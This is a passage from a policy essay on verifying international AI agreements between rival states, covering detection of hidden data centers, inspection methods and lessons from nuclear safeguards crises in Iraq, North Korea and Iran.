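| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | A 12-meter shipping container |

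Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt limit for reliable satellite detection rests on a single study, in which an image classifier recognized every data center above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Knowing where to look is harder than recognizing a data center in an image. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 megawatts may be too obscure to appear in any news report or database. Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity can also be too high or too low by a factor of two. If software scanned a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have 1,000 false alarms to rule out.

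These limits apply to owners who are not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but that nobody could rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Construction may reveal an undeclared site, but only while it is under way. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 chips on the seabed. Once the cluster was running, currents would usually disperse its heat before a satellite could detect it. A listening device would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 km to pick up its sound, and ships and wind farms make noise at the same frequencies. Building the cluster would be much harder to hide, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables.

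Repairs would also attract attention. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. A state could install spare equipment at great cost or keep sending repair ships. Teague and colleagues therefore consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than a mine or an ordinary-looking factory, where technicians and deliveries would seem normal.

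The last sign is the staff. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 to Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably leave out many who built and maintained the data centers. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would monitor where AI researchers work, which might reveal that a group of specialists had disappeared from public view. A secret project could manage with fewer people, though, and Baker and colleagues expect the number needed to fall as AI takes over more of the work.

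### Stockpiles, scattered clusters and military sites

Chips in a warehouse draw no power and need no cooling. A state that bought or smuggled them before an agreement took effect could store them until inspectors had finished their first search. The 450,000 chips that smugglers may have taken into China in 2024 and 2025 would be enough for four clusters of 100,000. A state could also report working chips as broken and keep them, so Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction.

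An owner who waited would lose some performance, since newer chips do more work per watt. Performance per watt has been growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which helps anyone who can still get new chips. If that continued for five years, work that now takes 130 megawatts would take about 12, close to the size below which satellites can't reliably detect a site.

A state could also split a cluster across several sites. Scher and Thiergart's figure of 5,000 chips per site implies about 5 to 7 megawatts a site, which is below that size. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, describes work at Google DeepMind that makes training across distant sites more practical. It predicts that such training will become common, even though this complicates policies to control the technology.

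Running a model takes much less equipment than training one. A security director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) put the minimum for a frontier-capable system at 8 to 16 chips, or at least 72 for designs that divide the model into specialized parts. Nobody could find a cluster of that size from the air. One copy of a model is not an intelligence recursion, but even the 12,000 copies in the earlier compute accounting example might escape notice, since they would in principle need about 6,000 chips and 6 megawatts. A state that obtained the weights of a sufficiently capable model could therefore run a secret project much smaller than the training runs that most searches are designed to find.

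Most of the signs have innocent explanations at a military base, which often has guards, backup power and construction that the government will not discuss. A state would also resist letting a rival's inspectors in. The United States and the Soviet Union set some precedent for openness by telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Inspectors also might not need to enter every building. If both sides agreed to let them measure the electricity going into a building, and the building had no other source of power, they could rule out a large cluster without learning what else was inside.

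### Access to suspect sites

The nearest equivalent to complementary access is a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one. Short notice should work well against large clusters, because nobody could remove 12,500 servers in a day without attracting attention, but it would work badly against model weights, which an employee could carry out on a drive. Baker and colleagues treat inspections for hidden clusters as only a supplement to their six layers, because inspectors first need a reason to visit a particular building.

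Environmental sampling, as used in nuclear inspections, has no known equivalent for AI, because chips leave no residue that identifies the work they did. Their heat, noise and vibration stop when the power goes off. Seismic sensors might detect underground cooling equipment, but analysts would have to place them near a site they already suspected, and the owner could dampen the vibrations. If inspectors arrived after the chips were gone, they could tell from the heavy cables and cooling pipes only what the hall could have held. Delaying inspectors would therefore help an AI project more than a nuclear plant.

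A government's refusal to admit inspectors would be evidence of an undeclared project, but not proof. In nuclear non-proliferation, other states may presume that a government that blocks inspectors is hiding a violation. But a government might also refuse because the building contains unrelated military secrets.

Some searches for undeclared AI projects need no one's permission. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools and identifies its database of public information as one of the easiest to copy. The IAEA's software collects news, scientific papers, commercial announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts discard what is irrelevant. Independent researchers could run a similar search for AI projects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*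 recommends adding satellite images to such a search, because permits and company publications are not enough on their own.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and a rival's intelligence

Baker and colleagues propose a whistleblower program that would let employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so that they could recognize a false one. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a state to silence them. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards might encourage them to come forward. In interviews, inspectors would keep to an agreed list of questions to protect other secrets. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

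These programs are better suited to declared companies than to hidden ones, because inspectors cannot arrange meetings with the staff of a laboratory they do not know about. They would have to rely on people outside the project who had contact with it, such as a supplier who delivered cooling equipment or a researcher who turned down a job there.

A secret project may be more likely to be exposed the longer it runs. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A secret project with an independent 10% chance of exposure each year would have a 65% chance of being exposed over ten years. But a well-run project might face most of its risk of exposure in the first year, when it recruits people and installs equipment.

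National intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects without the other state's consent. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to these agencies, because an international agency with its own spies would create new risks for every member. The IAEA accepts information that states volunteer about one another, and has often learned of violations from national agencies.

An AI inspectorate could do the same, but the state supplying the intelligence might be the one threatening sabotage. That state could invent a suspicion to get inspectors into a sensitive site, or exaggerate one to justify an attack. A sensible rule would let a rival's tip justify questions or a request for access, but require independent evidence before the inspectorate withdrew a certificate. Under this rule, however, a state that knew of a hidden cluster through a spy might withhold the proof to protect the spy, and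 the inspectorate would then go on certifying projects in a country that its rival believed was cheating.

### Adding up weak evidence

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares a combination of imperfect methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. Suppose each of the six layers has a 30% chance of detecting a hidden project during the life of a certificate. This figure is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the real ones. If the layers are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

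1 − 0.7^6 ≈ 88%.

The layers are unlikely to be independent. All three technical layers need an accurate list of the chips that exist, because inspectors will not notice the absence of a chip that was never listed. If these layers always succeed or fail together, they count as one, and the chance of detection falls to 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. If the state has already corrupted the chip registry, the technical layers detect nothing, and the other three give a 1 − 0.7^3, or 66%, chance of detection. A small, isolated and carefully chosen staff might defeat whistleblower programs, interviews and spies together, in which case those three would also count as one layer and the chance would fall to 30%.

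Suppose a rival starts with a 20% suspicion that a hidden project exists, and the search finds nothing.

| What the layers share | Chance of detection | Suspicion after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% | 3% |
| The technical layers succeed or fail together | 76% | 6% |
| The state has corrupted the chip registry | 66% | 8% |
| It has also isolated a small staff | 30% | 15% |

A rival that did not trust the registry would therefore learn less from a search that found nothing than the number of methods suggests. Adding a seventh method that used the same registry would not help. Checking the registry against factory records that the inspected state had never controlled would help, but only for chips made in those factories.

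## Who inspects, and what they may see

A rival will give an inspection more weight if it trusts the inspectors. The IAEA is a weak model because its strictest inspections apply only to states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China have "voluntary-offer" agreements instead. Each government lists the civilian plants it is willing to open, can take plants off the list, and doesn't have to offer any military sites. The agency inspects a few of the listed plants.

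The United States made its offer in 1967, when countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and spare American ones. Everyone knew the United States was making nuclear weapons, so nobody expected the offer to prove otherwise. Certifying AI projects would be harder, because the certificate would have to show that American and Chinese projects, the most likely targets of sabotage, are not threatening. If either government could choose which data centers to open to inspectors, it could offer ten that serve customers and withhold the one its rival feared.

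### American and Soviet missile inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union set a closer precedent when they inspected each other's missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited their long-range nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how the two countries ran these inspections themselves, without the IAEA. Each declared the numbers, types and locations of its missiles, and the other checked with satellites and with visits that mostly involved simple measurements. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could wait until they had landed to name the site they wanted to see, and their hosts then had nine hours to take them there.

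American inspectors also spent more than a decade outside a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, which had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25. Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. At Votkinsk, the Americans monitored the perimeter and gates, and could measure large vehicles on the way out and X-ray missile canisters. They had no access to the production line, so they could check what the factory shipped without learning how it worked. A recorder on the cables leaving a data center would similarly let inspectors check what leaves the site without access to the work inside.

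The same study found no known major failures in the INF and START systems, and found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems had grown out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union first relied on satellites alone, then accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles, and later accepted inspections of the more important long-range missiles.

Agreement is harder to reach on AI than on missiles. Missiles are easy to count, and the two arsenals were roughly equal. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that some of these treaties rested on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race whose winner could gain a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. Most frontier AI also belongs to private companies, so each government would need laws requiring these companies to keep records and admit foreign inspectors.

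### Multilateral, bilateral and third-party inspectorates

An international body could carry out inspections instead of the rivals themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would promote research, share AI's benefits and monitor compliance with safety rules. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes would first test frontier models, and governments would agree on safeguards at AI summits. The agency would begin monitoring compliance and trying out inspections of data centers only after that.

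Belfield's agency would certify a country's system of AI regulation, and only certified countries could import advanced chips. He expects this to be a strong incentive, because many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies. But it would have the least effect on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here. American companies design most of the chips, and China is developing its own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The agency could have less power over the leading countries than over others, as the IAEA does.

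| Inspectorate | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral agency | Many governments can rely on its findings | Leading powers may exempt themselves, and more people see the secrets |
| The two rivals | Each believes its own inspectors | Each suspects the other's inspectors of spying, and other states need not honor the certificate |
| Neutral third party | Its staff have less use for what they learn | Neither rival sees the evidence for itself |

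Daley's test case is a technical secretariat that the United States and China would govern jointly. It would receive narrowly defined records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access when the evidence suggested cheating.

States can also combine these types. Brazil and Argentina, which had both run nuclear programs outside full international safeguards, created a joint agency in 1991. It sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants, and the IAEA checks both countries too. An American–Chinese inspectorate could admit a few international observers to give other governments some reason to honor its certificates.

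### Why arms control is rare

Inspectors will learn more than whether the owner is following the rules, no matter who sends them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons, even when both sides would save money by doing so. Inspectors need enough access to judge whether a state is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. If a state cannot safely give as much access as its rival needs, the two will not reach an agreement.

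Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the great powers' arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. Iraq's fears had some basis. American newspapers later reported that intelligence gathered through United Nations weapons inspections had helped planners choose targets for the air strikes of December 1998.

Daley illustrates the difficulty with the test-ban talks of early 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than results from seismology. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

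Daley thinks AI makes this worse, because progress on one verification problem can aggravate another. More access gives more assurance but may expose valuable information, and restricting access to protect that information leaves doubt. Better AI tools for analyzing inspection data would help inspectors catch more violations, but would also let them infer more about everything else at the site. Domestic opponents of the agreement could then use any remaining doubt to demand still more access.

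### What a visit would reveal

Suppose inspectors from a rival state visit the 100,000-chip cluster used as an example throughout.

| What they examine | What it helps them verify | How it could help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Substation and power feeds | The site cannot run many more chips than declared | Identifies the transformers to destroy |
| Cooling plant | The heat load matches the chip count | Identifies the pumps whose loss would stop the cluster |
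| Network links | Which halls and sites could share a training run | Identifies the switches to hack |
| Rack layout | The declared chips are present | Shows which hall does the research |
| Software versions | Inspectors can repeat the declared work | Shows which known flaws to exploit |

Disclosing some of this does the owner little harm, because satellites can already photograph the substation and the cooling towers, and MAIM assumes that states can find and hit large data centers. What inspectors see inside is more sensitive, because it would help with the covert interference that would probably come before any open attack. That information also stays useful after the certificate ends, because the transformers and most of the cables will still be in the same places if the inspectorate declines to renew it after six months.

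The deterrence inequality shows roughly when an owner should accept the visit. A state that holds back loses pC on average, where p is its chance of being sabotaged and C is the damage. If a certificate cuts p from 30% to 10% but better targeting raises the damage by half, the expected loss falls from 0.30C to 0.15C, so the visit is worthwhile. If better targeting triples the damage, the benefit disappears. An owner who might want to break the rules later has another reason to refuse, since the visit would make the project easier to stop.

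The same site illustrates Daley's argument. Suppose inspectors worry that hourly power readings would miss a small undeclared training run, and ask for ten readings a second. A cluster's power use can rise and fall with each training step, so inspectors with good software might be able to detect the hidden run. They might also learn how long each step takes and how often the declared run fails, from which a competitor could learn a lot about the owner's methods. If the owner insisted on hourly averages, the inspectors would be no better off than before, and politicians who disliked the agreement would ask what the owner was hiding.

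Daley claims that an improvement can worsen another problem, though some improvements do not. Exactly repeatable software, for example, would reduce false alarms and make it harder to smuggle out weights. An improvement seems most likely to worsen another problem when inspectors gather more data, and less likely to when they find a more exact way to answer a narrow question.

### Hiding everything except the answer

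Under managed access, the host may cover equipment, switch off screens or keep visitors to an agreed route. START inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. In 2004, Brazil screened the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant from view. After a dispute, Brazil and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could check the surrounding pipes and valves without a full view of the centrifuges.

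Managed access works best when inspectors can check for a violation without seeing what the owner needs to keep secret. START inspectors only needed to count warheads, so the shape of a warhead could stay secret. In an AI laboratory, a new training method may be both the owner's most valuable secret and what its rival fears. Inspectors can still count the chips in a covered rack, but they cannot judge what the chips are doing.

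An information barrier is a machine that measures something secret and shows inspectors only an agreed result. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on one for plutonium from weapons. It would measure the radiation from a closed container, work out whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and above an agreed mass, and show only a green or a red light. The project ended in 2002, and no inspectorate put the system into routine use. For AI, the sealed-off computers proposed for checking workloads could act as the barrier, and might report only whether a training run had stayed below 10^24 FLOP.

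Inspectors could learn sensitive details even from yes-or-no answers if they asked enough questions. An inspector who could choose a new threshold for every question could halve the range of possible values each time, so ten answers would narrow the size of a training run to about a thousandth of the original range. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors could ask them. A failed check might indicate cheating or a faulty sensor, and to find out which, inspectors might have to see some of what the information barrier was hiding.

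Inspectors could verify some of the same things without a trusted machine in the building by using zero-knowledge proofs, which keep the data secret and can be checked on the inspectors' own computers. But generating such a proof takes far more computing than the original calculation, which makes it impractical for frontier training today. A proof would also cover only the calculation the owner chose to prove, so inspectors would still have to account for the other chips.

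Another option is to let neutral inspectors see the secrets and report only their conclusion. They would have less use for what they learned, but either rival might recruit them as spies, and few people outside the leading countries have run a frontier cluster. The owner might also try to choose its inspectors. States under IAEA safeguards can reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced ones. Even with good inspectors, a rival would have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence, as readers of evaluators' redacted reports do now.

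### Trusting the instrument

The owner fears that any instrument in the building will secretly record too much, and the inspectors fear that the owner has rigged it to show a green light. Checking the instrument afterwards is difficult because the owner won't let inspectors take it away once it has handled secret data.

One solution is for both sides to build the instrument together from simple parts. Britain and Norway tried this with an information barrier for checking nuclear warheads, in a project that began in 2007. Each side can also examine copies. Suppose the owner supplies 20 supposedly identical instruments, and the inspectors randomly choose one to use and ten to take apart. If the owner has rigged one, there is a 5% chance that the inspectors will use it and a 50% chance that they will take it apart. If the owner has rigged two, the chance that the inspectors will use a rigged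 one doubles to 10%. But in more than half of those cases they would find the other, so the owner's chance of cheating undetected is still slightly under 5%. The owner can take apart some of the remaining copies to check that they don't leak information.

This assumes that experts can recognize a rigged instrument when they open it, which is realistic for an optical splitter but not for a modern processor. Where inspectors need a lot of computing power, Cankaya's separate sets of computers, each trusted by a different party, may be safer. The owner would then have to isolate the inspectors' computers well enough that they can't send anything else out.

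Nvidia's chip tracking falls well short of this standard because one American company controls the chips, the software and the servers. Beijing already distrusts it, and American officials would probably be just as suspicious of a Chinese tracking system in an American data center.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are not yet close to discussing instruments. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of their trade consultations. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired it, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Later that month, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In statements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks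 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that they have not publicly explained who will staff the channel or what will follow an alert.

President Trump made clear that he did not want to go much further. He said the United States was at least a year ahead and added, "I'm not looking to open it up," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This fits Daley's argument in August that if a large enough lead brings a lasting advantage, the leader has little incentive to accept monitoring, although the country behind might welcome it.

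On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Such an exchange might help them agree on what counts as a dangerous capability, which they would need to do before issuing certificates. But they can compare methods without either side testing the other's models.

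Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an understanding that AI should not take major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. The Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only a more general call from Xi to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Counting chips would not show whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's.

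In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Mint reports that the Treasury, which Bessent heads, and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. This could make certification harder to negotiate, because inspectors would need to know how many chips China has and where they are, and American officials want the same information to enforce export controls. Beijing would have reason to suspect that the inspectors' request was a cover for enforcing those controls.

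United Daily News reported that the next AI dialogue would be held on November 27, again as part of the trade consultations. As of early December, neither government appears to have published a result. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

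## What safeguards findings have done in past crises

Nobody has yet issued an AI certificate, so the best evidence about whether one would protect its holder comes from nuclear crises in which inspectors had already reported on the threatened country. Governments designed safeguards to protect other countries from one that cheats, whereas an AI certificate would also have to protect the inspected party from other countries. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) traces the idea of safeguards to a November 1945 declaration by American, British and Canadian leaders, which called for safeguards "to protect complying states against the hazards of violations and evasions".

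### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors had accounted for the reactor's fuel that January. After the raid, the agency's director general, Sigvard Eklund, told its Board that Iraq had met its obligations. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack and cited the agency's finding.

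Israel's government worried that once the reactor was running, Iraq could put natural uranium around the core to make plutonium, and might hide this between inspections or expel the inspectors. Roger Richter, an American who had just resigned as an IAEA inspector, told the US Senate that inspections would not reliably detect such a scheme. The agency disagreed because it planned more visits once the reactor started. Israel also had reasons to act early, since bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material and Prime Minister Menachem Begin faced an election three weeks after the strike.

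As far as anyone knows, the inspectors' finding was correct. But it covered the declared fuel at a reactor that had not yet started up, and Israel feared what would happen over the next several years.

The raid probably made later verification harder. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had only been drifting toward a weapons option, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret program. The IAEA's members cut off technical assistance to Israel but did not suspend its membership. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that Iran, citing declassified American documents, now claims Washington prevented a full suspension by threatening the agency's budget.

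### Hidden programs in Iraq and North Korea

Iraq ran part of its secret nuclear program in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Throughout the 1980s, inspectors correctly confirmed that the declared fuel was in place. They saw only the agreed points, and never saw the equipment Iraq was using to try to enrich uranium with powerful magnets. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also drew up a crash plan to turn its safeguarded reactor fuel into a bomb before inspectors could react.

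An American-led coalition attacked in January 1991 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, so the inspectors' reports had little effect on the decision. Coalition pilots bombed the nuclear sites they knew about and missed others. Inspectors uncovered the full program only after Iraq's defeat, when the Security Council gave them much wider access.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists experts' explanations for this gap in the original rules. The negotiators thought that national intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, and that most states could not build a complete fuel cycle alone. They also thought that states would never give inspectors broad access. The first assumption proved wrong in Iraq, where intelligence agencies had missed much of the program too.

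The IAEA did better in North Korea. In May 1992, Pyongyang declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took swipe samples at the reprocessing plant. Chemical separation removes americium from plutonium, and more americium then builds up as one form of the plutonium decays, so the amount present indicates when the separation took place. The samples pointed to at least three rounds of separation, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had admitted. American satellite photographs also showed two places that looked like disguised waste stores. North Korea refused to open them and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

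In the spring of 1994, North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the ones that could have shown how much plutonium it had made. The Pentagon prepared a plan to bomb the site. President Bill Clinton pursued sanctions first, and former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang helped bring about an agreement in October that froze the plutonium program under IAEA monitoring. The inspectors' finding brought the United States and North Korea closer to war, but it also gave negotiators something specific to bargain over. North Korea's ability to shell Seoul probably did more than the finding to prevent an attack. The freeze lasted until 2002, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

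### South Africa's past production

South Africa's government cooperated with inspectors. It had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but it did not reveal the weapons program until March 1993. The IAEA had to work out whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had made.

Inspectors compared years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the uranium that had gone in, the enriched product, and the leftover material. They concluded that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced. The government also let them visit former weapons buildings and other sites they asked to see.

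No rival was threatening to attack by then, and South Africa's isolation was ending mainly because apartheid was ending. The case is therefore good evidence that inspectors can reconstruct past production when a country cooperates fully, but weak evidence that their findings protect anyone. An AI developer with equally complete records could help inspectors reconstruct its past training runs, but it could not help them rule out a spare copy of the weights.

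### Iraq, 2003

Iraq in 2003 is the strongest evidence against relying on a reassuring finding. Inspectors returned in November 2002 after a four-year absence. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had made 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. His experts had examined aluminum tubes that American officials thought were for centrifuges and found they were probably for rockets. They had also established that documents describing an Iraqi uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries.

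Nine days later, Vice President Dick Cheney said he thought ElBaradei was wrong, and added that the agency had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam Hussein was doing. The agency's failure before 1991 had made a later, correct finding easier to dismiss. American and allied forces invaded on March 20. Their own investigators later concluded that Iraq's nuclear program had ended in 1991.

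Washington had other reasons for the invasion. It suspected Iraq of keeping chemical and biological weapons, and UN inspectors still had questions about those. It had also favored removing Saddam Hussein since 1998. Better evidence about the nuclear program might not have changed the decision, and ElBaradei's request for a few more months had little effect.

### Iran under the 2015 agreement

Rivals have attacked Iran's nuclear program both secretly and openly while inspectors were working there. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked perhaps a thousand centrifuges at Natanz, an enrichment plant that the IAEA inspected regularly. Experts widely attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither has formally admitted it. The attack was close to the covert sabotage that states are expected to use against AI projects under MAIM. But Iran's record was poor at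 the time, since it had kept Natanz secret until 2002 and was enriching uranium in defiance of the Security Council.

Under the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits, including a 3.67% cap on enrichment, in return for sanctions relief. The limits kept it about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Inspectors could visit the main enrichment sites daily. Up to May 2018, their quarterly reports showed that Iran kept to the limits, except that it twice slightly exceeded the cap on heavy water, a material used in some reactors.

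The United States withdrew that month anyway. President Trump objected that several of the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles, and no inspection result could have resolved either objection.

The agreement may still have protected Iran for a time. Between 2010 and 2012, Israeli leaders considered bombing its nuclear sites, but nobody openly attacked them while all sides kept the agreement. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60% and had stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

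### The finding of June 12, 2025

Inspectors had also been investigating possible undeclared work from years earlier. Other governments had told them about at least some of the three suspected sites where they took samples. The samples contained particles of man-made uranium that Iran struggled to explain. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to account for such traces. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on June 22.

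Israel had been preparing the attack for months before the finding, although the dates alone suggest that the finding set it off. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had given the order in November 2024. By the time of the attack, Israel had badly weakened Iran's air defenses and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah, and Trump's deadline for a new nuclear deal had just passed. The Board's vote probably made the attack easier to justify and may have affected its timing.

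The finding was also narrower than Israel's accusation. A few days into the war, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. The agency and Israel largely agreed on how much uranium Iran had, but not on whether Iran was about to use it for bombs.

The attack also prevented an inspection. On June 12, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026). They have still not seen the plant, and the agency does not know exactly where it is.

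### Losing track of the uranium

When the bombing started, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At that level, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the significant quantity of 25 kg. The agency believes more than 200 kg of it is still at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but has been unable to check. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly cautions that the 440.9 kg figure describes the stock on June 13, 2025, and that losing track of uranium is not evidence that anyone has diverted it.

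The inspectors left Iran for their own safety at the end of June 2025. Iran suspended cooperation in July, then agreed in September on a procedure for resuming inspections. Inspectors visited several sites in November, including a research reactor in Tehran, according to Daily Sabah's *IAEA inspectors return to Iranian nuclear sites* (2025). Iran canceled the procedure later that month, after the Board passed another resolution against the country.

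On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Accounts differ on how much this war has affected nuclear sites. The news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), says the attackers hit some. The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections* (2026) reports no major strikes on them since June 2025.

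### The June 2026 memorandum

On June 17, 2026, Trump and Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum to end the war, the nearest thing so far to an inspection regime combined with an explicit promise of restraint. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) sets out the terms. Both countries promised not to attack or threaten each other. Iran reaffirmed that it would never acquire nuclear weapons and agreed that it would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end its sanctions. The two sides gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, which would cover future enrichment.

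American and Iranian officials immediately contradicted each other about whether inspectors could visit the enrichment sites. Grossi argued that the text settled the question, because the agency could not supervise the work without inspecting it, according to Gambrell (2026) of the Associated Press.

Fighting resumed about two weeks after the memorandum was announced, when the United States retaliated for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz that it blamed on Iran. A larger round of American strikes began on July 7. In Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026), each side accuses the other of breaking the agreement first. The memorandum lapsed in August without any inspection of the bombed enrichment sites.

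A dispute over shipping ended the promise of restraint before inspectors could report. An AI certificate would face the same risk if two governments that had agreed to honor it began fighting over trade or Taiwan.

### Where inspections stand in December 2026

As of early December, inspectors have no access to the bombed sites. In the latest quarter they inspected only the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr, in September. The agency said in its November 13 report that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Grossi has proposed a gradual return, but Iran has not accepted a timetable.

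The IAEA can still learn something about Iran's damaged nuclear sites without access to them. Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the facilities since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Satellites can show construction but not how much uranium is in a tunnel.

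Iran has set several conditions for letting inspectors back. In mid-November, a deputy foreign minister said the war must first end for good. Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that on November 29 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, added that the IAEA must condemn the attacks. Iran also argues that inspectors would gather intelligence for another attack. It has published no proof, but a survey of the damage would show an attacker which targets had survived.

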